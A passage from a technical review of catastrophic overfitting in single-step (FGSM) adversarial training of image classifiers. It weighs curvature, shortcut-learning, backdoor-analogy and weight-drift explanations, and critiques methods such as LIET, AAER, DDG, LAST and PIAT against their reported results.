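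Their network was very small, and they acknowledge that it could not perform as well as larger ones. Low alignment also does not always make FGSM fail. Suppose that a loss with two inputs has the gradient $(1,\,0.01)$ at the image and $(0.01,\,1)$ at the edge of the budget. The cosine between these gradients is only 0.02, but if both components stay positive throughout the budget, FGSM still finds the worst perturbation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against gradient alignment as a test for collapse than against the idea that collapse begins when the attack fails.

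The success of GradAlign and ELLE is evidence that curvature is a cause, but not proof. A penalty on curvature restricts the whole network, so it might also block some other process that needs a curved loss. GradAlign also fails on some data. Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty strengths on PathMNIST, and none gave more than 8.7% accuracy under PGD-10. If curvature is the cause, alignment along the attack direction must have fallen in those runs despite the penalty.

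If curvature is the cause, collapse should become more likely as the budget grows, which is what happened in every comparison of budgets above. Training with a multi-step attack should also collapse eventually if the steps are long, since each step still relies on a linear approximation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this with two-step PGD at large budgets, as did de Jorge and colleagues. Curvature along the attack direction should also rise before robustness falls, as Teymourian and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10.

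The view is less successful at predicting which run will collapse. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM with a random start lost its robustness after three epochs while plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse at the same budget, with 0.1% robust accuracy for plain FGSM and 16.5% with a random start. Chance may explain the disagreement, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with different seeds, given how much computation ImageNet training takes. But a random start shortens the perturbations, which should have made it the safer method both times. The curvature view does not explain why the loss curved in one set of runs and not in the other.

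## The view that the network learns a shortcut to the training attack

According to the shortcut view, training makes the loss curved because one-step attacks fail when the loss is curved, which makes the task easier. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. A network that uses this information can classify attacked training images correctly without becoming robust.

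For the three-input linear classifier used earlier, the FGSM perturbation alone identifies the label. With ε = 0.1, FGSM adds (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to every input with label +1 and (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) to every input with label −1. The linear classifier cannot exploit this, because each perturbation lowers the score of the correct label. A nonlinear network can exploit it if its response to the full perturbation differs from what its gradient at the clean image predicts.

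### Two early warnings

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017) reported that some of the ImageNet classifiers they had trained on one-step adversarial examples classified such examples more accurately than clean images. They called this effect *label leaking*. A one-step attack that uses the true label changes images in a simple, predictable way, and they suggested that the network had learned to recognise the change. They advised computing the attack from a different label, such as the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

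Tramèr and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that single-step training has *degenerate solutions*. The loss on one-step adversarial examples can be low either because the network is robust or because its gradients produce weak attacks. They found that the loss of networks trained this way curved sharply near the data, so one-step attacks missed harmful directions. As a remedy, they added adversarial examples computed on other networks with fixed weights, which the network being trained could not weaken.

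Later researchers have developed both ideas. Some argue that the network takes the label from the perturbation, and others that it disables the attack and then relies on features that a working attack would have destroyed.

### Adding an easy feature to the images

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, set out to cause collapse where it would not normally occur. They gave each class its own faint pattern $v(y)$ and added it to every image of that class:

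$$\tilde x = x+\beta\,v(y)$$

Each entry of the pattern is +1 or −1, so the pattern changes each pixel value by β levels. The patterns came from low-frequency waves, which overlap strongly with the content of natural images. The researchers then trained an 18-layer residual network on the altered CIFAR-10 images with FGSM and measured robustness with 50-step PGD.

At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images did not collapse. With the patterns added, the outcome depended on β:

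- When β was well below ε, the network ignored the patterns and was about as robust as before.
- When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero.
- When β was well above ε, robust accuracy was high, because no allowed perturbation could erase the pattern.

In the middle case, the pattern identifies the class of a clean image, but an attacker can hide it. In a simplified linear model, let γ be the most that an image's own content can add to or subtract from the pattern. A classifier that uses only the pattern withstands perturbations up to β − γ. If β is 8 and γ is 3, an attacker with a budget of 6 can defeat it, so a robust classifier also has to use the rest of the image.

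Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which features the networks used by giving them images with the right pattern, with no pattern, and with another class's pattern. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the network from ordinary training relied on the patterns alone, while the PGD-trained network combined them with the original content. The FGSM-trained network also combined them until about epoch 8, when training collapsed and the network began to rely on the patterns alone.

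This is causal evidence because the researchers changed only the images, not the network, attack or budget. They got similar results on four other datasets, with a wide residual network, and with random patterns instead of waves. On ImageNet-100, even 50-step PGD failed to find adversarial examples for the collapsed networks, but AutoAttack found them.

The experiment shows that an easy but fragile feature can cause collapse, but not that this happens with ordinary photographs. In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the high-frequency components, which contain the finest detail, from CIFAR-10 images. At 8/255, FGSM training then reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 0% on the original images. PGD training barely changed (49.7% compared with 50.6%), so the filter did not simply make the images much easier to classify robustly. But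 at 16/255, FGSM training collapsed with or without the filter, so fine detail cannot be the only source of the problem.

### Taking the label from the perturbation

In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the other version of the shortcut, which they call *self-fitting*. They took networks that had collapsed during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, assigned each image a random label, added the FGSM perturbation computed for that label, and measured how often the network predicted the label. FGSM should make the given label less likely, so a normal network would match the random labels less than 10% of the time. The collapsed networks matched them up to about 40% of the time with a perturbation size of 8/255, and more than 90% of the time with 16/255.

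When He and colleagues gradually enlarged the perturbation on a test image, small perturbations made the given label less likely, but perturbations close to ε made it more likely. This happened for wrong labels as well as the correct one. A dip in the loss around the correct label would not produce this result by itself, so the test adds to the curvature evidence.

The timing gives less support to the idea that self-fitting causes the collapse. Robustness disappeared suddenly, but the match with random labels grew gradually after the collapse. The network may therefore learn to use the label information mainly after the attack has failed.

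He and colleagues also looked for the part of the network responsible. The first layer of their residual network has 64 channels, each the output of one filter. They removed the channel whose output varied most across the training images. In a network that had collapsed at 8/255, this lowered accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. Removing the corresponding channel from a network that had not collapsed lowered its FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. The collapsed network's apparent resistance to FGSM therefore depended on one channel that contributed little to its accuracy on clean images. In a wide residual network, which has only 16 such channels, removing one also lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points.

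When training continued without the channel, the network regained robustness to PGD for some epochs and then collapsed again. The channel therefore contributes to the collapsed network's behavior, but further training can produce a substitute for it. Starting each FGSM step from a seven-step PGD perturbation also did not prevent collapse at 16/255.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the perturbations after collapse as meaningless, which seems to conflict with these results. In their runs, the perturbations stopped pointing towards the added patterns and shifted to high frequencies. But a perturbation that looks like noise can still encode a label if the network responds to it consistently. The random-label test measures that response directly, while a comparison with the added patterns can miss it.

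### Removing label information before the attack

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) tests whether a perturbation computed from one image can impose its label on other images. The researchers computed an FGSM perturbation for each class from a plain grey image and added it to ordinary images. In networks that had collapsed at 16/255, the perturbation determined the prediction for 44% of images on average, though the result varied widely between runs. Perturbations computed from random noise did so for only 11%, so the effect depends on the source image.

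At 8/255, the figure for the grey image was 10.5%, about chance level for ten classes. Training collapsed at this budget too, so collapse does not require label information that transfers between images. The random-label test still found a clear effect, which suggests that the label information at this budget is mostly specific to each image.

The method that the paper proposes, LIET, tries to keep label information out of the training attack:

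1. Compute a perturbation for each class from the grey image, and repeat this every ten batches on CIFAR-10 as the weights change.
2. For each batch, randomly either add the perturbation for each image's own class to the image or subtract it. Replace part of it with noise for variety.
3. Compute the gradient at this starting point, but apply the resulting FGSM step to the original image.
4. Train on the attacked image with softened labels and a penalty on differences between the predictions for the clean and attacked images.

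The researchers calculate that the grey-image perturbations add less than 1% to the computation of FGSM with a random start, although the whole method took 36% longer to train. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, LIET kept 25.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FGSM with a random start had 0%. But the softened labels and the penalty could also help prevent collapse, so this comparison is only weak evidence that removing label information makes training stable.

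### Large weights in the early layers

In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of a residual network, one layer at a time, and measured how much the loss changed. Before the collapse, the early layers were the least sensitive. During the collapse, they became sensitive before the other layers did, and they ended up the most sensitive. The largest singular values of their filters, which measure how strongly the filters can amplify an input, nearly tripled.

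Lin and colleagues then removed weights from the first five layers of a network that had collapsed at 16/255. Removing the smallest weights made little difference. Removing the largest 10% cut accuracy under FGSM by 22 points, from 26%, and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Doing the same in the last few layers had less effect. They conclude that the large early weights form *pseudo-robust shortcuts*, which let the network resist one-step attacks without learning real robustness.

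Removing those weights is an intervention, and it links them to the network's performance against FGSM. But a network with 2.65% robust accuracy is still almost defenceless, so calling this a partial restoration of robustness is generous. The starting FGSM accuracy of 26% is also far below the near-perfect accuracy that He and colleagues observed at the smaller budget of 8/255.

Preventing the shortcuts from forming provides better evidence. Lin and colleagues' training method, LAP, shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss before it computes each update. The shift is strongest in the first layer and shrinks to almost nothing in the last. One backward pass supplies both this shift and the attack on the image, so LAP needs no extra passes. The method prevented collapse, as expected if shortcuts cause it. However, training under shifted weights also favours smoother networks in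 general, which could itself prevent collapse.

### Attacks that make an image easier

FGSM can fail on a few images before a network collapses. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call an adversarial example *abnormal* if the attack step lowers the loss:

$$L(x+\eta+\delta)<L(x+\eta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the random start and $\delta$ is the FGSM step. If the attack starts from the clean image, an abnormal example is one with a lower loss than the clean image.

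In a CIFAR-10 run at 16/255, a small number of abnormal examples appeared before the collapse at epoch 9. Their number rose 19-fold in that epoch and reached about 66 times its earlier level in the next. During the collapse, robustness fell to almost zero in 18 weight updates, as the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

Much of this correlation is built into the definition, because the count has to rise when FGSM stops working. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Lin and colleagues left the abnormal examples out of training. The collapse came later but still happened. Training on these examples therefore speeds up the collapse, as one would expect if each update deepens the dip in the loss where the example landed, but something else must start the process.

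Their remedy, AAER, penalises the network for producing abnormal examples. If $n$ of the $m$ examples in a batch are abnormal, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2\,D+\lambda_3\max(V_{\text{abn}}-V_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big)$$

$D$ is the average drop in loss on the abnormal examples. $V_{\text{abn}}$ and $V_{\text{norm}}$ are the average squared changes in the logits on abnormal and normal examples. The count $n$ changes only in whole steps, so it provides no gradient and only makes the penalty stronger when more attacks fail. Training stayed stable with this penalty and needed little extra computation. But a step up the gradient can lower the loss only if the loss curves, so AAER also penalises curvature along the attack direction, and its success fits the curvature view equally well.

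### Collapse as a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by adding a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and giving them all a chosen label. The network then predicts that label whenever the trigger appears. A related technique, *unlearnable examples*, perturbs every training image but leaves the labels correct, so that a network trained on the images learns the perturbations and performs badly on clean images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* argues that collapse is a weaker form of this second case, with FGSM generating the perturbations.

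If the network learns a shortcut to the training attack, the perturbations for each class should share a pattern. To test this, the researchers kept a running average of the FGSM sign patterns for each class and added a training penalty that pushed new patterns away from it. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16/255, FGSM training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty and 14.8% with it. The penalty also prevented collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a second type of single-step attack.

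The result is hard to interpret. In the published formula, the weights affect the penalty only through the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. The penalty as written could not change the weights, so a working version must use some smoother quantity. A penalty on smooth input gradients might stabilise training by changing the curvature of the loss, even if no trigger existed.

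Other measurements in the same paper fit the trigger account poorly. The FGSM patterns for different classes were clearly separate before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards. Patterns for the same class were also less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although a shared trigger should make them more alike. The researchers reply that the trigger is only a small component of the perturbation, and that what matters is how uniformly the network responds to it.

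They also tried treatments for backdoored networks. After a collapse, they trained the whole network on clean images for one epoch and then resumed adversarial training. All three runs ended stable, with an average accuracy of 15.1% under AutoAttack, though they warn that collapse tends to return after this treatment. Retraining only the first layers failed in all three runs. Resetting those layers to new random values, freezing them and retraining the rest worked in all three. These results fit the layer-wise evidence that the early layers hold much of the shortcut, provided that one epoch of retraining is too little to remove it from them.

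The longer-lasting remedy penalises outlying weights. For a layer $l$ whose weights have mean absolute value $\bar w_l$, each weight $w$ adds

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+10^{-5}}-10\Big)\,|w-\bar w_l|$$

to the loss. For a positive weight five times the layer's average, the exponential factor is only about 0.002. At eleven times the average it is 1, and at fifteen times it is about 55. The penalty therefore leaves most weights alone and acts strongly on a few. At 16/255, it kept all three runs stable, with an average of 15.7% under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent collapse, and clipping large weights only partly helped.

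The same penalty also worked against unlearnable examples. With perturbations of 4/255, it raised clean accuracy from 17.5% to 86.7%, which supports the claim that the two failures have something in common. At 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.6% with the penalty, compared with 86.3% with adversarial training. The researchers found that stronger perturbations can dominate what the network learns without outlying weights. Outlying weights may therefore be only one way the shortcut forms.

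*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism* borrows the idea of separate pathways for clean and attacked images from *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), which compares a network's internal features on the two kinds of image. The earlier study used one penalty on the feature differences to prevent collapse and another to induce it. Doing both is better evidence of a causal link between these differences and collapse than preventing collapse alone, though the penalties may also change the curvature of the loss.

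### Which images set it off

Some training images seem to contribute more to collapse than others. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class. They raised the budget for one group to 16/255 and left the others at 8/255. Training remained stable when they raised it for the images with the highest confidence, but was prone to collapse when they raised it for those with the lowest, most of which the network already misclassified.

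Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with 32 groups of only four images. Raising the perturbation budget to 12/255 for low-confidence groups could still trigger collapse. Lowering it to 4/255 for the least confident group improved clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points. They call the problem *error amplification*. When the network cannot yet classify an image from its content, a strong perturbation reinforces the mistake and gives the network an artificial feature to learn.

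The researchers varied the budget on these images directly, so the experiment shows that it affects stability, but not that the network learned a shortcut from the images. Low-confidence images also tend to have larger input gradients, because the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches one. They may therefore be largely the same images on which training collapsed first in the step-size experiments behind ATAS. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, also link collapse to the training loss of individual examples, and train high-loss and low-loss examples differently.

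Zhao and colleagues' method, DDG, sets the budget by rank within the batch. If ranks $r$ run from the least to the most confident image, the budget in intensity levels is

$$\xi(r)=8+2\big[\tanh(r-8)-\tanh(120-r)\big]$$

In a batch of 128, this gives a budget near 4 to roughly the eight images with the lowest confidence and a budget near 12 to the eight with the highest. Nearly all the others keep the usual budget of 8. For misclassified images, DDG also adjusts the training label to strengthen the correct class and weaken the most likely wrong one. A further penalty keeps the network's predictions smooth.

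On CIFAR-10, DDG reached 60.4% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 56.4% for TDAT, the method it builds on. Under AutoAttack, the two were nearly equal, at 48.08% and 48.06%. The gain also disappeared under C&W, an attack that targets the margin between classes instead of the cross-entropy. DDG seems mainly to make cross-entropy attacks less effective, so its PGD score is poor evidence that correcting error amplification makes a network more robust.

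### Does the shortcut only restate the curvature?

None of these shortcuts could work on a linear loss, because a full FGSM step would always raise the loss, whatever label information the perturbation carried. One could therefore object that curvature is the whole explanation and that the shortcut only describes what a curved loss permits.

The answer depends on what first makes the loss curve. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the sharpest curvature around an image. On images with added patterns, this eigenvalue rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but ended about 100 times higher under FGSM. Because the early rise also occurred under PGD, where training did not collapse, a failed attack cannot have caused it. The researchers attribute the rise to the network becoming more nonlinear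 to combine the easy pattern with harder features of the image.

They tested this by removing from each image whatever overlapped with the patterns, then adding the patterns. Training did not collapse at any of the strengths and budgets they had used before, and curvature stayed low under both attacks. Since changing how the features interact changed the curvature, the features are an earlier cause than curvature in these datasets. There is still some doubt about the exact mechanism, because removing the overlap also makes the pattern easier to use robustly, so the network may have had an easier task.

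GradAlign and N-FGSM also prevented collapse on the altered images, but they needed stronger settings as the pattern became more useful for classification. This would be expected if the features encourage the network to learn the shortcut and curvature makes the shortcut possible. GradAlign aligns the gradients at the clean image and a random point nearby. When He and colleagues instead aligned the gradients at the clean image and its FGSM example, training still collapsed. They suggest that the network can satisfy this penalty by using the label information in the FGSM example.

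For ordinary images, the evidence that features come first is mostly that training behaves much as it does on the altered images. Curvature on unaltered CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also rises under both kinds of training and then explodes only under FGSM, but nobody has identified the features responsible. A more direct test would extract the label pattern from a collapsed network, add it to the images in a stable run, and check whether that run collapses. The backdoor paper leaves this experiment to future work.

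## The view that the weights drift and that past weights can hold them

The fourth explanation is that the instability comes from the optimisation trajectory. Liu and colleagues attribute it to inconsistency between consecutive updates, while Pan attributes it to a drift of the weights that hardly affects the training loss. Both use weights from earlier in the same run to keep training stable.

### Responding from the previous weights

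Liu and colleagues argue that a network can hardly learn how the attack depends on its weights when the attack and the weights both change at every update. The attack was not computed from the previous weights, so it should do less damage to a network that uses them.

Their method, LAST (for "Learn from the Past"), keeps the previous weights as a proxy model, $\omega_i=\theta_{i-1}$. For each batch, it works as follows:

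1. Compute the perturbation $\delta_i$ against the current weights $\theta_i$, as in ordinary FGSM or PGD training.
2. Take a trial step from the proxy with learning rate $\beta$, giving $\tilde\omega=\omega_i-\beta\,\nabla_\omega L(\omega_i,\,x+\delta_i,\,y)$.
3. Store $\theta_i$ as the next proxy, and move the current weights a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to the trial point: $\theta_{i+1}=\theta_i-\gamma(\theta_i-\tilde\omega)$.

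Liu and colleagues usually set $\gamma$ to 0.8. The revised version of their paper adds a short proof that the weights converge, but the proof assumes that $\theta_i-\tilde\omega$ shrinks during training, which is most of what it is meant to prove. The proof also bounds the change between consecutive trial points by $\beta M$ times the change in the proxy, where $M$ is an upper limit on how fast the gradient can vary, but this omits the change in the proxy itself. Including it makes the factor $1+\beta M$, which is greater than 1, so the bound does not force the steps to shrink.

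### The same update written as momentum

Substituting the second step into the third gives

$$\theta_{i+1}=\theta_i-\gamma(\theta_i-\theta_{i-1})-\gamma\beta\,g,\qquad g=\nabla_\theta L(\theta_{i-1},\,x+\delta_i,\,y)$$

Optimisers with momentum add a fraction $m$ of the previous step to the next one, which usually speeds up training. LAST has the same form with $m=-\gamma$, except that its gradient comes from the previous weights. At $\gamma=0.8$, every update first undoes 80% of the one before. Liu and colleagues compare their rule to momentum optimisers but don't mention that the sign is reversed.

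A negative sign is hard to reconcile with the aim of making consecutive steps agree. If the gradients of successive batches were independent noise, consecutive steps would be uncorrelated under plain gradient descent but have a correlation of −0.8 under LAST. Liu and colleagues also train with an ordinary momentum of 0.9, and their algorithm does not show where this momentum is applied. If it applies to the trial step, the correlation under the same assumption would fall from 0.9 without LAST to about 0.36 with it.

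LAST does reduce how far the weights travel. Under a constant gradient, the step $v$ settles where $v=-\gamma v-\gamma\beta g$, so

$$v=-\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\beta g$$

At $\gamma=0.8$, this is 44% of a plain gradient step, and random movement over many updates shrinks by the same factor. So over the long run, LAST behaves much like ordinary training with less than half the learning rate. Liu and colleagues don't report running the original methods at a correspondingly lower rate, so their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

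Setting $\gamma=1$ gives $\theta_{i+1}=\theta_{i-1}-\beta g$. The even-numbered and odd-numbered weights then form two interleaved training runs, each learning from attacks on the other. Liu and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell slightly when they raised $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 1.

Research on two-player games gives a better reason to expect the negative sign to help. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (2026) explains that negative momentum partly stops the players from circling a solution, so more of each step goes towards it. In *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018), Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues proved that alternating updates with negative momentum converge in a simple adversarial game. They also found that it helped in training generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real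 ones.

Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, worked out the trade-off between stability and speed near an equilibrium. When the players interact strongly and move simultaneously, the largest stable step size is proportional to $(1-m)^2/(1+m)$. This factor is 1 without momentum and 16.2 at $m=-0.8$. Negative momentum therefore makes larger steps safe, but positive momentum converges faster when steps are sufficiently small. Their analysis does not cover the noise from training on random batches.

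None of these results covers LAST, because its attacker does not take one small step per round but searches for a near-worst perturbation from scratch. In the one-weight game from earlier, the loss is $\theta\delta$ and the attacker chooses $\delta=1$ or $\delta=-1$ to match the sign of $\theta$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at 0.25, plain updates end up alternating between 0.05 and −0.05. LAST with $\gamma=0.8$ ends up alternating between 0.2 and −0.2. A steady swing between $A$ and $-A$ requires $2A=2\gamma A+\gamma\beta$, so

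$$A=\frac{\gamma\beta}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

and at $\gamma=1$ the swings grow without limit. They are large because the attack does not fit the proxy. When the current weight is negative, the attacker picks $\delta=-1$. At the previous, positive weight this perturbation lowers the loss, and the gradient there pushes the weight further from zero. The game exaggerates the problem, since a single update rarely reverses the best attack on a deep network. But it shows that computing the response from weights that the attack does not fit can also make oscillation worse.

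### What LAST gains

The first version of Liu and colleagues' paper reports improvements in robust accuracy of up to 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 20.5% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are relative and compare PGD-10 training with and without LAST under AutoAttack at 16/255, twice the budget of the training attack. Accuracy rose from 13.09% to 14.30% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.67% to 8.03% on CIFAR-100, gains of 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

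The table gives mean accuracies over three seeds for an 18-layer residual network trained at 8/255. Each cell shows the original method's accuracy first and its accuracy with LAST second.

| Method and dataset | Clean images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, CIFAR-10 | 81.9% → 82.2% | 47.1% → 47.7% | 13.1% → 14.3% |
| PGD-10, CIFAR-100 | 49.5% → 48.2% | 21.1% → 23.1% | 6.7% → 8.0% |
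| FGSM with random start, CIFAR-10 | 83.6% → 81.7% | 41.8% → 42.1% | 7.3% → 8.1% |
| GradAlign, CIFAR-10 | 81.0% → 79.2% | 43.2% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 10.2% |
| Fast-BAT, CIFAR-10 | 82.0% → 79.7% | 45.5% → 45.5% | 11.0% → 12.2% |

With LAST, the three single-step methods gained at most 0.3 points of robust accuracy at the perturbation size used in training, less than each original method varied between seeds. All three lost about two points of clean accuracy. They gained about one point at 16/255, so for these methods LAST mostly trades clean accuracy for robustness to larger perturbations. A wide residual network trained with GradAlign improved more, from 42.8% to 45.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, but that comparison used only one seed.

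The improvement on CIFAR-100 is larger, but its size depends on the attack. At 8/255, LAST raised the accuracy of PGD-trained networks by 5.4 points under PGD-10 but only 2.0 under AutoAttack. More than half of the gain under PGD-10 therefore seems to come from making that attack less effective, as with some of the methods in the previous section.

Liu and colleagues also present lower variation between seeds as a sign of stability. For FGSM with a random start, the standard deviation under AutoAttack fell from 0.68 to 0.19 points. With three seeds per method, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the scores were normally distributed. For GradAlign, the standard deviation rose slightly.

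LAST adds little computation, as expected from the pass count. It increased the time per update by 3.2% for FGSM with a random start and by less than 1% for GradAlign and Fast-BAT, whose updates already take about three times as long.

Neither version of the paper measures the inconsistency that LAST is meant to correct. Liu and colleagues infer consistency from smoother curves of test loss and robust accuracy, though one could measure it by recording the angle between consecutive updates with and without LAST. In their PGD-10 runs, the robustness of ordinary training peaked after the first drop in the learning rate, while LAST kept improving after the second. This is a useful result on robust overfitting, but slower movement of the weights could explain it as well as more consistent updates could.

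### How much self-distillation contributes

The most dramatic result in the paper is a single-step run at 16/255 in which the original method collapses and LAST does not. In that run, Liu and colleagues also changed the loss. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher. Their self-distillation term uses the proxy as its own teacher, by making its output on the attacked image match its output on the clean one:

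$$L_{\text{SD}}=\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\tau(x+\delta),\,p_\tau(x)\big)+(1-\mu)\,L(\omega,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The method divides the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before converting them to the probabilities $p_\tau$. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, which gives the less likely classes more influence on the comparison. With three classes and logits of 6, 0 and 0, the first class has a probability of 99.5% at $\tau=1$ and 58% at $\tau=6$.

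They used $\tau=6$ and $\mu=0.95$, which leaves only 5% of the weight on the usual loss, so self-distillation is a large change to the training objective. It also requires running the clean image through the proxy. Liu and colleagues measured the 3.2% overhead without self-distillation, so that figure does not include this extra step.

Their ablation shows that self-distillation contributes most to preventing the collapse. LAST without it slowed the collapse and somewhat improved the best robustness reached, but robustness still fell. Only the combination remained stable. One would also expect smaller steps to slow the collapse, and they used $\gamma=0.4$ in this experiment, which reduces the long-run step to 29% of a plain gradient step.

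The ablation includes no run that uses self-distillation without the proxy. Self-distillation penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, much like the consistency penalties in several other methods. It could prevent collapse by keeping the loss smooth, whatever weights it acts on. The published curves for these runs show robustness only under PGD-10, so gradient masking could also explain some of the apparent stability.

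### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging uses past weights more simply. Training proceeds as usual, while the program keeps a second set of weights and updates it after every step:

$$\bar w\leftarrow\tau\,\bar w+(1-\tau)\,w$$

Here $w$ is the current weights and $\bar w$ is their exponential moving average (EMA). With Pan's setting of $\tau=0.9995$, the average effectively covers about the last 2,000 updates, or five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) instead takes an equal average of weights saved at several points in training. Neither method changes how $w$ is trained, and the average replaces $w$ as the network when training ends.

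Averaging the weights cancels movements that go back and forth, as in the one-feature game from earlier, and keeps those that persist. In deep networks with batch normalisation, the means and variances stored for $w$ are wrong for $\bar w$. Pan found that an averaged network does no better than chance with these statistics, and recomputed them from 4,096 training images before each measurement.

Liu and colleagues argue that averaging cannot replace their update rule. Their most direct evidence comes from Tiny-ImageNet, where they added SWA to the competing methods. LAST reached 17.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 16.5% for PGD training and 17.5% for the best competitor. This suggests some benefit beyond averaging, although they don't report variation between seeds for this comparison.

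### Continuing from the average

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, let the average influence training. (They are a different group from the one that developed LAST.) At the end of epoch $n$, their method, PIAT, mixes the new weights $\theta_n$ with the interpolated weights from the previous epoch, and the next epoch starts from the mixture:

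$$\theta'_n=\lambda_n\,\theta'_{n-1}+(1-\lambda_n)\,\theta_n,\qquad \lambda_n=\frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

Because epoch $n$ started from $\theta'_{n-1}$, one can rewrite this as

$$\theta'_n=\theta'_{n-1}+\frac{9}{n+10}\,\big(\theta_n-\theta'_{n-1}\big)$$

PIAT therefore keeps a shrinking fraction of the weights' movement in each epoch, from 82% in the first to 45% in the tenth and 7% in the 120th. Within an epoch, the weights still move at the full learning rate.

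The method grew out of a toy experiment. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a small network with five-step PGD to separate two noisy rings of points, one inside the other. Robust accuracy oscillated, dropping suddenly when the decision boundary moved far within one epoch. Interpolation made the boundary move less. They had chosen a high learning rate of 0.5 to make convergence as difficult as on real images, so the experiment shows the oscillation but doesn't identify its cause in ordinary training. They rejected a lower learning rate as a remedy, arguing that it slows convergence and leads to overfitting later.

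They also offer a theorem that the interpolated network's predictions stay close to those of the previous epoch when $\lambda$ is close to 1. This follows because the weights move only a short way. The theorem does not show why the previous epoch's network should do better on new images.

PIAT's measured effect on robust overfitting is clearer. For an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.3% at the best checkpoint to 41.4% at the end. With PIAT, it fell only from 48.8% to 48.0%. On CIFAR-100, PIAT reduced the drop from 4.3 points to 1.0.

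These PIAT runs also used NMSE, which rescales the logits of the clean and attacked images to the same length and penalises the remaining difference. Training with NMSE alone reached 46.6% on CIFAR-10, hardly more than plain PGD training, so interpolation accounts for most of the gain on that dataset. On a wide residual network, interpolation without NMSE raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100.

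Two comparisons would have made the case stronger. One is PGD training with an ordinary weight average, which also smooths the trajectory but needs no change to the training run. The other is a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to $9/(n+10)$. Every PIAT run used a multi-step attack, so the results concern gradual robust overfitting and do not show whether interpolation can stop a sudden collapse.

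### A path that the training loss barely registers

Pan studied sudden collapse directly. Pan trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, three times with different seeds, and saved both the trained weights and their EMA throughout the collapse. The main test draws a straight line from the average to the trained weights:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

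Pan measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD-10 at points along this line, computing a new FGSM attack at each point. Six of the 12 pairs of saved weights came from before the collapse and six from after it. On every line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, and the loss at the collapsed end was no lower than the average. On the lines from after the collapse, robustness fell by 69 to 77% of its value, with most of the drop coming after $\alpha$ passed 0.6 to 0.8.

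Pan concludes that no barrier separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones. The network moved to weights that solve the training problem about as well as the robust ones, and the training loss does almost nothing to push it back.

How flat the path is depends on what the change in loss is compared with. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a softer one. At a strength of 0.4, the standard form assigns 64% to the correct class and 4% to each of the other nine, so the loss cannot fall below 1.44. If the measured loss includes this smoothing and stands at 1.8, training can lower it by at most another 0.36. A 7.5% change would be 0.135, more than a third of that remaining reduction.

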